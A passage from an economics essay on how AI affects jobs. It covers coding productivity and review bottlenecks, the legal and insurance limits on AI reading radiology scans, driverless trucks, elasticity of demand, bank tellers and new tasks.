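Developers with interactive agents changed more than eight times as many lines of code and released a fifth more software. With autonomous agents added, the tools together raised commits by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent.

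Some of the extra code is probably padding, since AI tools tend to write longer code than people do, but padding cannot explain why pull requests rose so much more than releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute that gap to the work people still do after the code is written, mainly reviewing it and launching the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. Because they fitted a simple model to the autocomplete figures alone, the estimate is better evidence that a bottleneck exists than of its exact size.

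In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, when the average active programmer submitted 2.09 times as many as before the announcement. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each programmer's own use of AI, but cannot tell how much of the rest came from AI.

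Pull requests tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each had twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having AI review them. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written still took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to approval.

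The bottleneck eased because the company decided to check less of the code by hand. The share of changes that programmers later had to reverse did not rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly fall. But that measure would not detect code that works today and becomes hard to maintain in two years. A hospital or a bank might not accept that risk.

Customer demand can also be a bottleneck. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent. Either the additional apps were poor, or people had no more time and attention to give them. Neither study can show how many programmers firms needed as a result, and the evidence on young programmers'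 employment is separate.

### Faster spread and cheaper adoption

AI has spread faster among programmers than the history of electricity would suggest. Electricity took three decades to go from 10 to 80 per cent of factory power. The share of new US code written with AI rose from 5 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in early 2025, according to a study in Science described in Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. A 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues found that more than 70 per cent of developers used AI every day.

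But a programmer can start using AI in an afternoon, just as a factory owner could replace a steam engine with an electric motor without moving any machines. The gains from that first step were small in both cases. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, which describes the same study in *Science*, puts the gain in programmers' output at 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024. All of it came from experienced programmers, although beginners used AI for more of their code.

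AI may lower the cost of its own adoption, which is a stronger reason to doubt that it will follow the historical pattern. Coding agents can write the software that connects an AI system to a firm's records, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that adopted them. Agents that operate ordinary office programs may not need that software. For example, an agent can look up the electricity company's billing records in an old database through the same screen that an employee uses.

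When Svanberg and colleagues cut engineering costs to a fifth of their original level in the MIT study, the tasks worth automating rose from 23 per cent of vision-task pay to no more than 33 per cent, because data and other costs remained. Cheaper programming alone therefore removes only part of the obstacle to automation. General models that need no special training data remove more of it, though someone still has to decide how the work should change and who is responsible for mistakes.

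How quickly firms benefit from adopting AI depends partly on whether the gains come from better models or from practice. If they come from better models, a firm gets them with each update and the J-curve should be short. Demirer and colleagues favour the better-models explanation. Among people who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect on commits levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. The effect did not rise in this way for autocomplete users, whose tool stayed the same.

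He and colleagues found that output grew with the amount of AI a programmer had already used, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after a new model came out. The second result is weak because only 36 programmers in the comparison were still working without AI by the last release. Heavy users may also have been more productive to begin with. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the evidence does not show which matters more.

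He and colleagues also found that AI raised programmers' output by about 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Old code, like the old factories David studied, still works and is expensive to rebuild. New firms have nothing to rebuild, and if they can organise their work around AI from the start and undercut established competitors, workers at the older firms could lose their jobs even if their own employers never adopt the technology.

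## Licences, liability and safety rules: radiologists and truck drivers

The software company that tripled its pull requests did not have enough reviewers, so it let AI check most of the code, and it needed nobody's permission to do so. A hospital that wanted AI to read most of its X-rays would have to satisfy a safety regulator, the public health insurers, its own liability insurer and perhaps a union, even if the software never made a mistake.

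Licences, liability and safety rules can keep people in work even after a machine can do their job cheaply. A licence reserves a task for people with certain qualifications. Safety regulators decide which machines a company may sell and what they may do unsupervised. Health insurers decide whose work they will pay for. Courts decide who compensates the victim of an error, so firms avoid machines that no insurer will cover. Unions bargain or sue to protect their members' work. Any one of these can keep a machine out of use, so a government can relax one rule without changing employment.

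Radiologists and truck drivers are the usual test cases. In the 2010s, forecasters often named them among the first workers AI would replace, but both are still in demand, for rather different reasons.

### Hinton's advice

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics quotes a similar prediction from a paper in a leading radiology journal, that there might soon be "no specialty called radiology."

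In 2025 Hinton said he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he expected radiologists to become more efficient by working with AI. That narrows his forecast to a claim about what machines can do, which has held up much better than his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice made sense only if better machines would soon reduce the need for radiologists. Specialist training takes five or six years, so if hospitals had stopped taking new trainees in 2016, the United States would now be missing about five years of new radiologists. At roughly a thousand a year, that is 5,000 people from a workforce of about 40,000.

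### Numbers, training places and pay

The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not count radiologists separately, but it reports American Medical Association figures showing that the number who mainly treat patients rose from 28,444 in 2000 to 36,493 in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists had grown by about 10 per cent over the past ten years. That is slower than the 15 per cent a decade between 2000 and 2019, and radiologists' share of all doctors had already begun to slip by 2019. By his figure, the profession still grew in a decade when Hinton had expected it to become unnecessary.

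According to Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, US programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before. Radiologists' average pay that year was $520,000, 48 per cent above 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real increase was closer to a tenth. A later survey by the medical website Medscape, which Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, puts 2025 pay at $571,000, up 9 per cent in a year.

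In May 2026 a recruiting site for radiologists counted 7,469 active job postings, equivalent to almost a fifth of the workforce, although employers may advertise the same vacancy more than once. Of these postings, 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The technologists who operate the scanners are also in short supply. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a labour market of its size would normally have. O'Donnell and Jones both run training schemes for these jobs, so they have an interest in the shortage, but their figures come from a labour-market data company.

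### What the software may do

Part of the explanation is that no product could read every kind of scan. In 2017 the model CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But Mousa notes that a typical product answers one question about one kind of scan, such as whether a chest scan shows a broken rib. Products for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60 per cent of the total, yet those conditions account for a minority of scans. Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a different hospital, with different scanners and patients. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

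By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Almost all of them assist a doctor. Radiologists use them to decide which scans are urgent, improve image quality and summarise reports, according to experts interviewed for CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

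The FDA classes radiology software as either assistive or autonomous. The maker of an assistive tool has to show that it performs as well as a product already on the market, and a licensed doctor still reads the scan and signs the report. An autonomous tool needs no doctor, but its maker has to prove that it will reject any image that is blurred, comes from an unusual scanner or is of a kind it can't read reliably. The FDA sets a higher standard for autonomous tools because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

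IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease caused by diabetes, is one of the few tools that have met this standard. It may examine only adults not already diagnosed with the disease. It needs two photographs of the back of the eye at a minimum resolution, and if glare or poor focus spoils them, it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist. Mousa adds that a company that retrains an approved model needs a new approval, so the software in hospitals tends to be older than the best available.

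More general tools are in development. In June 2026 the FDA gave its "breakthrough" designation to Aidoc's software, which writes a preliminary report on a chest X-ray, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). A similar product received the designation in November, as its maker announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not allow the company to sell the product. Both products write drafts, which a doctor would still have to turn into reports.

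### Who pays for the reading

Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurers for older and poorer people, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. A hospital that let software read these patients' scans alone would save the radiologist's time but lose the fee, so the software would have to be worth more to the hospital than the whole payment.

Payment rules can also speed up adoption, even of a poor tool. In 1998 the FDA approved early software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays), and in 2001 Medicare started paying radiologists $7 more per screening if they used it. By 2010 they used it on about 74 per cent of US mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics found that clinics with the software did 20 per cent more biopsies but detected no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

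That episode also casts doubt on how much safety a doctor's signature adds. The best argument for the signature is that people and machines make different mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical example of software that finds 95 per cent of the nodules in a lung scan when radiologists find 90 per cent. The radiologists would still catch some of the 5 per cent that the software missed. If the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, the software and the doctor together would miss one nodule in 200.

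Doctors may check scans less carefully once they trust the software. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, specialists reading mammograms with computer prompts found barely half the cancers, while a group reading the same films without prompts found 68 per cent. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer, apparently because many doctors took the absence of a prompt as reassurance. A rule requiring a signature guarantees a job for the person who signs, but it provides an independent check only if that person still reads the scan carefully.

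### Liability and insurance

Diagnostic errors account for about a third of US malpractice payouts, so a hospital that lets software read scans without a doctor needs insurance. Mousa found that insurers now commonly cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed, and that one insurer, Berkley, sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

Their caution makes sense even if the software makes no more mistakes than a person. Suppose each of 100 radiologists has a 1% chance each year of making an error that leads to a large claim. The insurer can expect about one claim a year and will seldom see more than three. If a single program reads for all 100 instead, and has a 1% chance each year of a defect that leads to 100 such claims, the average is still one claim a year, but the insurer has to be able to pay 100 claims at once.

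Malpractice payouts can outweigh the savings from automation. If a radiologist's reading cost $30, the software's cost $2 and the average payout for a missed diagnosis were $500,000, one additional payout for about every 18,000 scans would cancel the saving. A hospital would therefore want strong evidence about rare errors, which small studies cannot provide.

A manufacturer can solve the liability problem by taking on the risk itself. The company behind IDx-DR promises to reimburse clinics for harm its software causes, provided they followed the FDA's conditions exactly. This works for one narrow test whose conditions fit on a label. It would be much harder for software that reads every kind of scan, because the manufacturer would have to cover errors across most of radiology.

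### Law, other tasks and demand

A study of staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and checking requests for scans. The O-ring argument applies to jobs with bottleneck tasks like these.

Radiologists' caseloads also grew by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, according to a study in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. The US population is ageing, more people have health insurance, and AI tools have made some scans quicker and cheaper.

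A rough calculation can separate the effects of law, other tasks and demand. Suppose a group of hospitals has 100 radiologists who divide their time as in the 2012 study, and all their work grows in line with the number of scans. Jeff Chang, a former radiologist whose company sells report-writing software, says the software saves close to an hour a shift, which would be about a tenth of a ten-hour shift.

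| What AI does | Radiologists needed for the same number of scans | Radiologists needed for 25 per cent more scans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100 | 125 |
| Drafts reports, and a radiologist reads every scan | 90 | 113 |
| Reads every scan alone | 64 | 80 |

The case with AI drafts and 25 per cent more scans looks most like the past decade, when demand grew by more than enough to offset the time saved. If AI could read every scan and the law allowed it, demand would have to rise by 56 per cent to keep all 100 radiologists busy. Such a rise is possible. Mousa reports that the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. But growth since 2018 has been less than half the 56 per cent required.

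The rule that a doctor must read every scan therefore protects about a quarter of the jobs in this example, and the tasks other than reading protect nearly two-thirds. For radiologists who only read scans, the rule protects almost the whole job. A reader who commented on Mousa's essay pointed out that many radiologists who work from home now do this all day, with almost no contact with patients. The reader also argued that regulation and payment rules explain more of the profession's success than demand does.

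The calculation also assumes that the software can read every scan, which no approved product can do. Until recently the law probably cost radiologists' employers little, because it banned something they could not have done safely. The law matters more now, at least for simple and common scans.

### The argument in New York

In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, head of New York City's public hospital system, told a conference that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if the rules allowed it. He wanted AI to read mammograms first and radiologists to check only the ones it marked as abnormal. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, he asked other hospital chiefs why they were not all pushing to change New York's regulations. The head of a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare called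 the idea a "game-changer".

This is the clearest evidence that law now holds back some automation, since employers who would save money say it does. But they judge the software as buyers. David Lubarsky, who runs another hospital network, told the same meeting that when its AI calls a mammogram clear in a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong only about three times in 10,000. Most women who attend screening have no cancer, so even a test that called everyone healthy would rarely be wrong. If five women in every 1,000 had cancer, that test would be wrong 50 times in 10,000. Three in 10,000 would then be a good result, but it would mean missing about one cancer in 17.

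Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, predicted that leaving readings to AI alone would immediately harm and kill patients. The radiology director for Los Angeles County's health department called the idea unrealistic, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a report from a radiology conference. The Doctors Council (2026), which represents doctors in Katz's own hospitals, said it would accept technology that strengthened their judgement but not any that replaced it. These critics know the work best, but they also have the most to lose. Only a trial in ordinary hospitals could show whether AI can safely read scans alone, and the present rules make one difficult to run.

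### Truck drivers

Many writers on automation in the 2010s thought driverless trucks would be the first use of self-driving technology to cost people their jobs, because motorway driving is repetitive and trucks cover the same routes. The more alarming estimates put three million jobs at risk, but they counted drivers of all kinds. Only about 1.7 million people drive heavy trucks, or about two million including the self-employed.

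The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.80 million heavy-truck drivers in 2008, 1.96 million in 2018 and 2.03 million in 2019, including the self-employed. Their number grew 8.9 per cent between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6 per cent for all jobs. The bureau had projected 12.9 per cent growth for drivers, but total employment also fell short of its projection, and no driverless trucks were hauling freight commercially at the time. It then projected almost no growth from 2019, to 2.06 million drivers in 2029.

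Progress on autonomous trucks was slow until recently. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, calls the industry of the early 2020s a graveyard of failed start-ups and research projects. By June 2026 the autonomous trucks of Aurora Innovation, one of the leading companies, had driven 440,000 miles. That is about as far as four or five long-haul drivers travel in a year, at perhaps 100,000 miles each.

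Aurora has since launched a second generation of trucks, and the freight company Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500. The manufacturer that equips them aims to be equipping 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Volvo and its partners have also started a service in Texas, and Aurora expects its revenue in 2027 to be two and a half times its level in late 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

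If each driverless truck did the work of three drivers, because it does not need to sleep, producing a thousand trucks a year would replace 3,000 drivers a year, or about 0.15 per cent of the occupation. Most drivers would not notice a loss that small, but it is almost exactly the number of jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the occupation to add each year before 2029. The occupation could therefore stop growing quite soon after production reaches that rate, and shrink if production keeps rising.

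### Texas and California

Texas and California have had different rules for driverless trucks, so comparing the two states shows roughly how much the law delayed them. Some of these trucks already drive on public roads in Texas with no backup driver on board, as Mogg (2026) reports in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*. California banned even testing autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) until 28 April 2026. According to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, the ban kept Aurora and its competitor Kodiak off the roads of their home state for years.

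California's law clearly delayed testing there, but Texas let the trucks run and they still replaced hardly any drivers, so the technology and its cost must have been the main obstacles nationally. Law matters more as the trucks improve. California's first permits, issued to Aurora and Kodiak in August, require a safety driver behind the wheel and mostly keep the trucks off roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less. A truck running from Texas to Los Angeles therefore still needs a person for the last part of the journey, and a company that has to pay a driver as well as buy the equipment saves nothing on wages. Federal limits on driving hours favour automated trucks, though, because human drivers must stop and rest while an automated truck can drive through the night.

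On 5 August the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, asked a California court to repeal the new rules allowing heavy driverless trucks. It argues that the state's vehicle department failed to study and publish the rules' economic effects, and gave too little weight to the danger to other road users. Winning would probably only delay the trucks, since the department could do the missing study and issue the rules again. A union has even less bargaining power against a new freight company with no drivers, because it has no members there who could strike.

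### Is radiology a special case?

People who doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment now often cite radiology. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, argues that the pessimists mistook reading scans for the whole job. Herpfer similarly concludes that most complex jobs are reasonably safe in the medium term as long as AI cannot do every part of them. He compares radiologists with accountants, who moved into advisory work after spreadsheets took over their calculations.

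The objection is that few workers have so much protection. Nobody needs a licence to write software or explain an electricity bill, no public insurer requires a person to do it, and mistakes seldom lead to lawsuits. Customers of these businesses also see the price, whereas a patient with insurance hardly notices what a scan costs. Training places limit the number of radiologists, so extra demand raises their pay instead of bringing in many new ones. Mousa's own counterexample is content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from social networks, where each decision matters less. Machines make 94 per cent of those decisions at Facebook and 98 per cent at Instagram.

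Mousa replies that many skilled jobs resemble radiology because their tasks are varied, mistakes have serious consequences, and customers want more of the work when it gets cheaper. The calculation for the 100 radiologists partly supports this, since nearly two-thirds of the jobs remained without any legal protection. Lawyers, engineers and hospital doctors probably fit the description, but telephone agents, people who write standard documents and radiologists who only read scans mostly do not.

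The ten years since Hinton's prediction are therefore reasonable evidence that automating a task need not destroy a job made of many tasks. They are much weaker evidence about jobs in which the automated task is most of the work, because the law did not allow hospitals to test that case in radiology.

### How quickly rules can change

A Berlin company, Vara, gained permission in early September 2026 to sell software in the European Union that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (2026) calls this the world's first such clearance. European screening programmes have two people read every mammogram, and Vara estimates that about 97 per cent turn out normal. The permission covers only routine screening, and at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram the software does not report as normal.

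Software that clears some mammograms without a radiologist could greatly reduce radiologists' work. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year, with two radiologists reading each mammogram, needs 200,000 readings. If the software cleared half the women, the programme would need 100,000 readings, or 50,000 if only one radiologist read each remaining mammogram.

Although the software may be sold, each country's guidelines still decide whether a screening programme may adopt it, according to VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening*. VI Partners is an investor in Vara, so it has an incentive to present the software as ready. Vara's main published study, which the company paid for, compared mammogram readings by two radiologists with and without AI support. The radiologists found more cancers with AI, but the study did not test the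 software working alone on the cases it now clears.

According to MedTech Dive, Vara also sells a system that monitors the scanners and the software's daily results, and can return a clinic to full reading by radiologists if something changes. This safeguard may have helped persuade the regulator. But it requires clinics to be able to find radiologists at short notice, so a careful programme could not cut its staff as far as the arithmetic suggests.

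Medicare could change its payment rule much faster than hospitals could adjust the number of radiologists they train. A doctor who starts specialist training in 2027 will finish in about 2032. The decision to start depends heavily on whether insurers will then still require a person to read every scan.

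## When cheaper output creates more work

In the nineteenth century, power looms automated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers rose. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, attributes this to cheaper cloth. People bought so much more of it that the mills needed more weavers, even though each yard took very little of their time. Many economists expected the same to happen with AI, so that employment could hold up even if firms adopted it quickly. Whether it does depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall.

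### The elasticity rule

James Bessen, who studies technology at Boston University's law school, turned the argument into a simple rule in a chapter published four years later (Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*). If a weaver earns w an hour and makes A yards an hour, and competition keeps the price down to the cost of labour, a yard costs w/A. The mill needs one hour of work for every A yards it sells. If the elasticity of demand is ε, sales grow in proportion to A^ε as the price falls, so employment L follows:

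L ∝ A^(ε − 1)

The next table applies the rule to a doubling of productivity, which halves the price.

| Elasticity of demand | Sales | Employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | No change |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

Faster progress does not necessarily eliminate more jobs. If productivity quadruples, employment halves when the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and doubles when it is 1.5. Bessen therefore thought that the speed of AI progress alone could not show whether employment would rise or fall.

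The rule holds only if the price falls in step with productivity, which requires the automated work to make up most of the cost. Suppose an electricity company's call centre accounts for 3 per cent of each bill, and AI does a quarter of its work at no cost. The bill then falls by 0.75 per cent. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, customers use only about 1.1 per cent more electricity. For every 100 call-centre workers it had, the company now needs 76, rather than the 75 it would need if electricity use stayed the same. Cheaper calls can save more jobs than that only if customers call more often. The rule is more likely to hold for translation and legal advice, because customers pay mostly for the labour.

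### Cash machines and bank tellers

The best-known modern example is the bank teller. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines paid out cash and took deposits, which had been much of a teller's job, and between 1988 and 2004 the average number of tellers in an urban branch fell from 20 to 13. But a branch with fewer tellers was cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches to compete for customers, and the number in urban areas rose by 43 per cent. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling financial products, especially to small businesses. Bessen found that the total number of teller jobs did not fall.

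New urban branches alone don't explain why the number of tellers held up. With 43 per cent more branches and 13 tellers in each, there would have been 7 per cent fewer tellers, so something else must have kept the national total up. Cash machines were also not the only reason for the new branches. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan say in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* that deregulation made the long expansion possible. The case is good evidence that growth in an industry can offset automation, but weaker evidence that automation caused the growth.

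Teller employment then fell steeply, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The figures come from two series with slightly different coverage.

| Year | Teller jobs |
| --- | --- |
| 2007 | 607,960 |
| 2010 | About 560,000 |
| 2020 | 423,570 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 |

The first figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, and the last two from its *Tellers*. Over the 18 years they cover, 44 per cent of the jobs disappeared. The number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since dropped by roughly 20,000, or about a fifth, so the remaining branches must also have fewer tellers on average.

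The main reason is that customers started banking on their phones. Narayanan and colleagues found that banks now close about 5 per cent of branches a year in areas where customers are quickest to move their money for a better interest rate, and less than 2 per cent where customers are slowest. Customers who move their money quickly also tend to be comfortable with digital banking and seldom visit a branch. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but phones gave customers less reason to visit them. In 2007, an economist could have correctly cited the previous thirty years of teller employment as a reason not to worry about automation, but would have been badly wrong about the next eighteen.

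### Why jobs in an industry rise and then fall

Bessen found the same rise and fall, over much longer periods, in American cotton, steel and car manufacturing. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles grew almost thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so the industry needed about three times as much labour. By 1958 broadwoven textile mills had fallen to a little over 300,000 production workers, and by 2011 to 16,000. The primary steel industry fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000 over the same period.

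Baumol's theory, in which workers move to activities where productivity grows slowly, can explain why mill employment fell but not why it rose. Output per hour grew by about 3 per cent a year in nineteenth-century cotton and steel, compared with 2.3 to 2.6 per cent in grain farming. By that theory, workers should have left the mills for the farms, but they moved from farms to mills.

Bessen attributes the pattern to a change in how buyers respond to price. People value some uses of a product more than others. They will pay a lot for their first set of clothes, less for a spare set, and even less for curtains. While the price of cloth is high, most uses aren't worth it to buyers, and each price cut brings in many new ones. Once cloth is cheap enough for nearly every use, another cut increases sales very little.

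A small example shows how this produces a rise and then a fall. Suppose people have uses for 100 yards of cloth, with values spread evenly from zero to £10 a yard, and they buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. Weavers earn £8 an hour and at first make one yard an hour.

| Price of a yard | Yards sold | Hours of weaving | Elasticity at that price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £8 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
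| £4 | 60 | 30 | 0.67 |
| £2 | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |
| £1 | 90 | 11 | 0.11 |

Productivity doubles with each row. The first doubling raises total hours by half, and the next two together cut that higher total by almost two-thirds. Employment peaks when the price is £5, where the elasticity is exactly 1.

Bessen's estimates for the real industries follow this course. In cotton, the elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995; in steel, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982; and in cars, from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. He calls these figures very rough. His model leaves out substitutes, and actual employment dropped below its predictions when imports took part of the market, after 1982 in steel and after 1995 in textiles. The model fits the data very closely, but this is a weak test because prices mostly fell and incomes mostly rose throughout the period.

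If the pattern also holds for office work, the outcome for each service depends on how much unmet demand it still has. Financial advice seems to have had plenty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 30 per cent more personal financial advisers in 2018 than in 2008, even though automated advice spread in those years. It suggested that cheaper advice may have reached people who could not afford an adviser before. Demand for medical scans has also grown, but by less than half as much as radiologists would need if software read every scan. Demand for software seems closer to saturation, since developers with AI tools released 30 per cent more software but people did not use new apps more than before.

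The simple rule leaves out how fast prices fall. Unmet demand for cotton cloth lasted most of a century, so the weavers' grandchildren faced the decline in jobs. If AI cuts the price of a service by as much in five years, the same workers could live through both the hiring and the layoffs. Bessen limited his argument to the ten or twenty years after 2019, partly because he expected some markets to be saturated by the end of that period.

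### New tasks

Even where demand for a product stops growing, firms may find new things for people to do. Desktop publishing led to fewer typographers but more graphic designers, and automatic phone systems replaced switchboard operators while firms hired more receptionists. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) built a model in which such new tasks are the main force countering displacement. They call this force the reinstatement effect.

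If an industry spends the same amount on each of ten tasks and people do seven of them, workers receive 70 per cent of its income. If machines take over one more task, the workers' share falls to 60 per cent, and the industry has to sell a sixth more, by value, to pay the same total wages. If a new task for people then replaces one that machines did, the share returns to 70 per cent without any growth in sales. In the model, automation always reduces the workers' share, and new tasks always raise both that share and the demand for labour.

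No statistical office counts tasks, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the balance between displacement and reinstatement from US industry data. They concluded that employment had grown more slowly in the three decades before 2019 than previously because displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly. These data cannot easily separate automation from other things that reduce labour's share of income, such as weaker unions, so the result is more convincing about the direction than about the causes. Later work by Autor and colleagues also indicates that the balance was shifting against workers before ChatGPT. According to *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), that work found that displacement had intensified over four decades and that new work had not always kept pace.

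The reassuring half of the model depends on people having an advantage over machines in the new tasks. They usually did when each machine did one thing, because someone had to design a new machine to take over each new task. A general-purpose AI system may be able to do a new task from the start. Checking AI-written code, for example, was a new task that should have created work for programmers, but the software company that He and colleagues followed soon gave much of the checking to AI.

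### Benjamin Jones's case for excellent machines

People eat only so much, so demand for food did not grow enough to preserve farm jobs, and agriculture's share of American workers fell from 80 or 90 per cent in the eighteenth century to less than 2 per cent. Yet real income per worker is now about 25 times what it was then, and workers still receive about two-thirds of national income. Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth models) uses this history in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) to argue that workers should hope for AI that is far better than they are at whatever it takes over.

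His argument combines cheap output with bottlenecks. A machine slightly cheaper than a worker replaces the worker but hardly lowers the price of the output, and much of the income goes to the machine's owner. A vastly cheaper machine makes its output almost free, so customers have more to spend on other things, and that money goes to tasks people still do. Combine harvesters have helped bring the farm price of corn down to about 10 cents a pound, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4, mostly because of transport, processing, packaging and shop work.

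We can test this with the economy of 100 people and 100 tasks described earlier, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. Machines now do half of the tasks at a cost of r, where a person used to cost 1. Firms can rent as many machines as they like at that cost, and competition makes them pass the savings on to customers. Everyone still in work then earns (2 − √r)² times their old real pay. The table gives the total pay of all workers, which was 100 before automation.

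| Cost of the machine (person = 1) | All 50 displaced workers find other work | Half of them do | None do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 111 | 83 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 167 | 125 | 84 |
| 0.25 | 225 | 169 | 113 |
| 0.1 | 284 | 213 | 142 |

Jones is right that better machines are better for workers, since every column rises from top to bottom. But workers as a group can gain even from a machine that is only 10 per cent cheaper, provided that at least 41 of the 50 displaced people find other work. If none of them do, total pay recovers only once the machine costs about a third as much as a person, and all of that pay goes to the workers who kept their jobs. So the claim that workers gain only from vastly superior machines is about right if displaced people don't find new work quickly, but too strong if they do.

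The table is also optimistic because it is based on a model in which firms can add machines without limit. Where buildings or equipment are scarce, displaced workers push pay down as they crowd into the remaining jobs.

It is unclear where current AI falls on this scale. Jones expects large savings wherever AI works, because electricity costs much less than wages. However, Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that the average saving was about 14 per cent, which is close to the top row, and people still have to check the output.

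Jones accepts that rapid displacement can undo the benefit. In 1830 English farm labourers rioted after threshing machines took away much of their winter work, though places with other jobs nearby had few or no riots. The 25-fold rise in income came over two centuries, too slowly to help those labourers.

### When the savings do not reach customers

Both the elasticity rule and Jones's argument assume that competition brings prices down. Suppose productivity doubles, but the firm cuts its price by a quarter instead of a half and keeps the rest as profit. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 54 per cent and employment falls by 23 per cent. Under full competition, employment would have risen by 41 per cent. The elasticity would have to be above 2.4 for the firm to keep all its workers. Industries with few competitors are therefore more likely to lose jobs to automation, even when customers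 would respond strongly to a lower price.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see a danger in competition too, because workers are also customers. In their illustrative example, a worker who earns £100 loses her job to an AI system that costs £30. She recovers 30 per cent of her lost income and would have spent half of the remaining £70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses £35 of sales. A firm with nine equal rivals bears only £3.50 of that loss and saves £70, so it automates the job, and its rivals do the same. With these numbers, when there are very many firms, they automate twice as many tasks as would maximise their combined profits.

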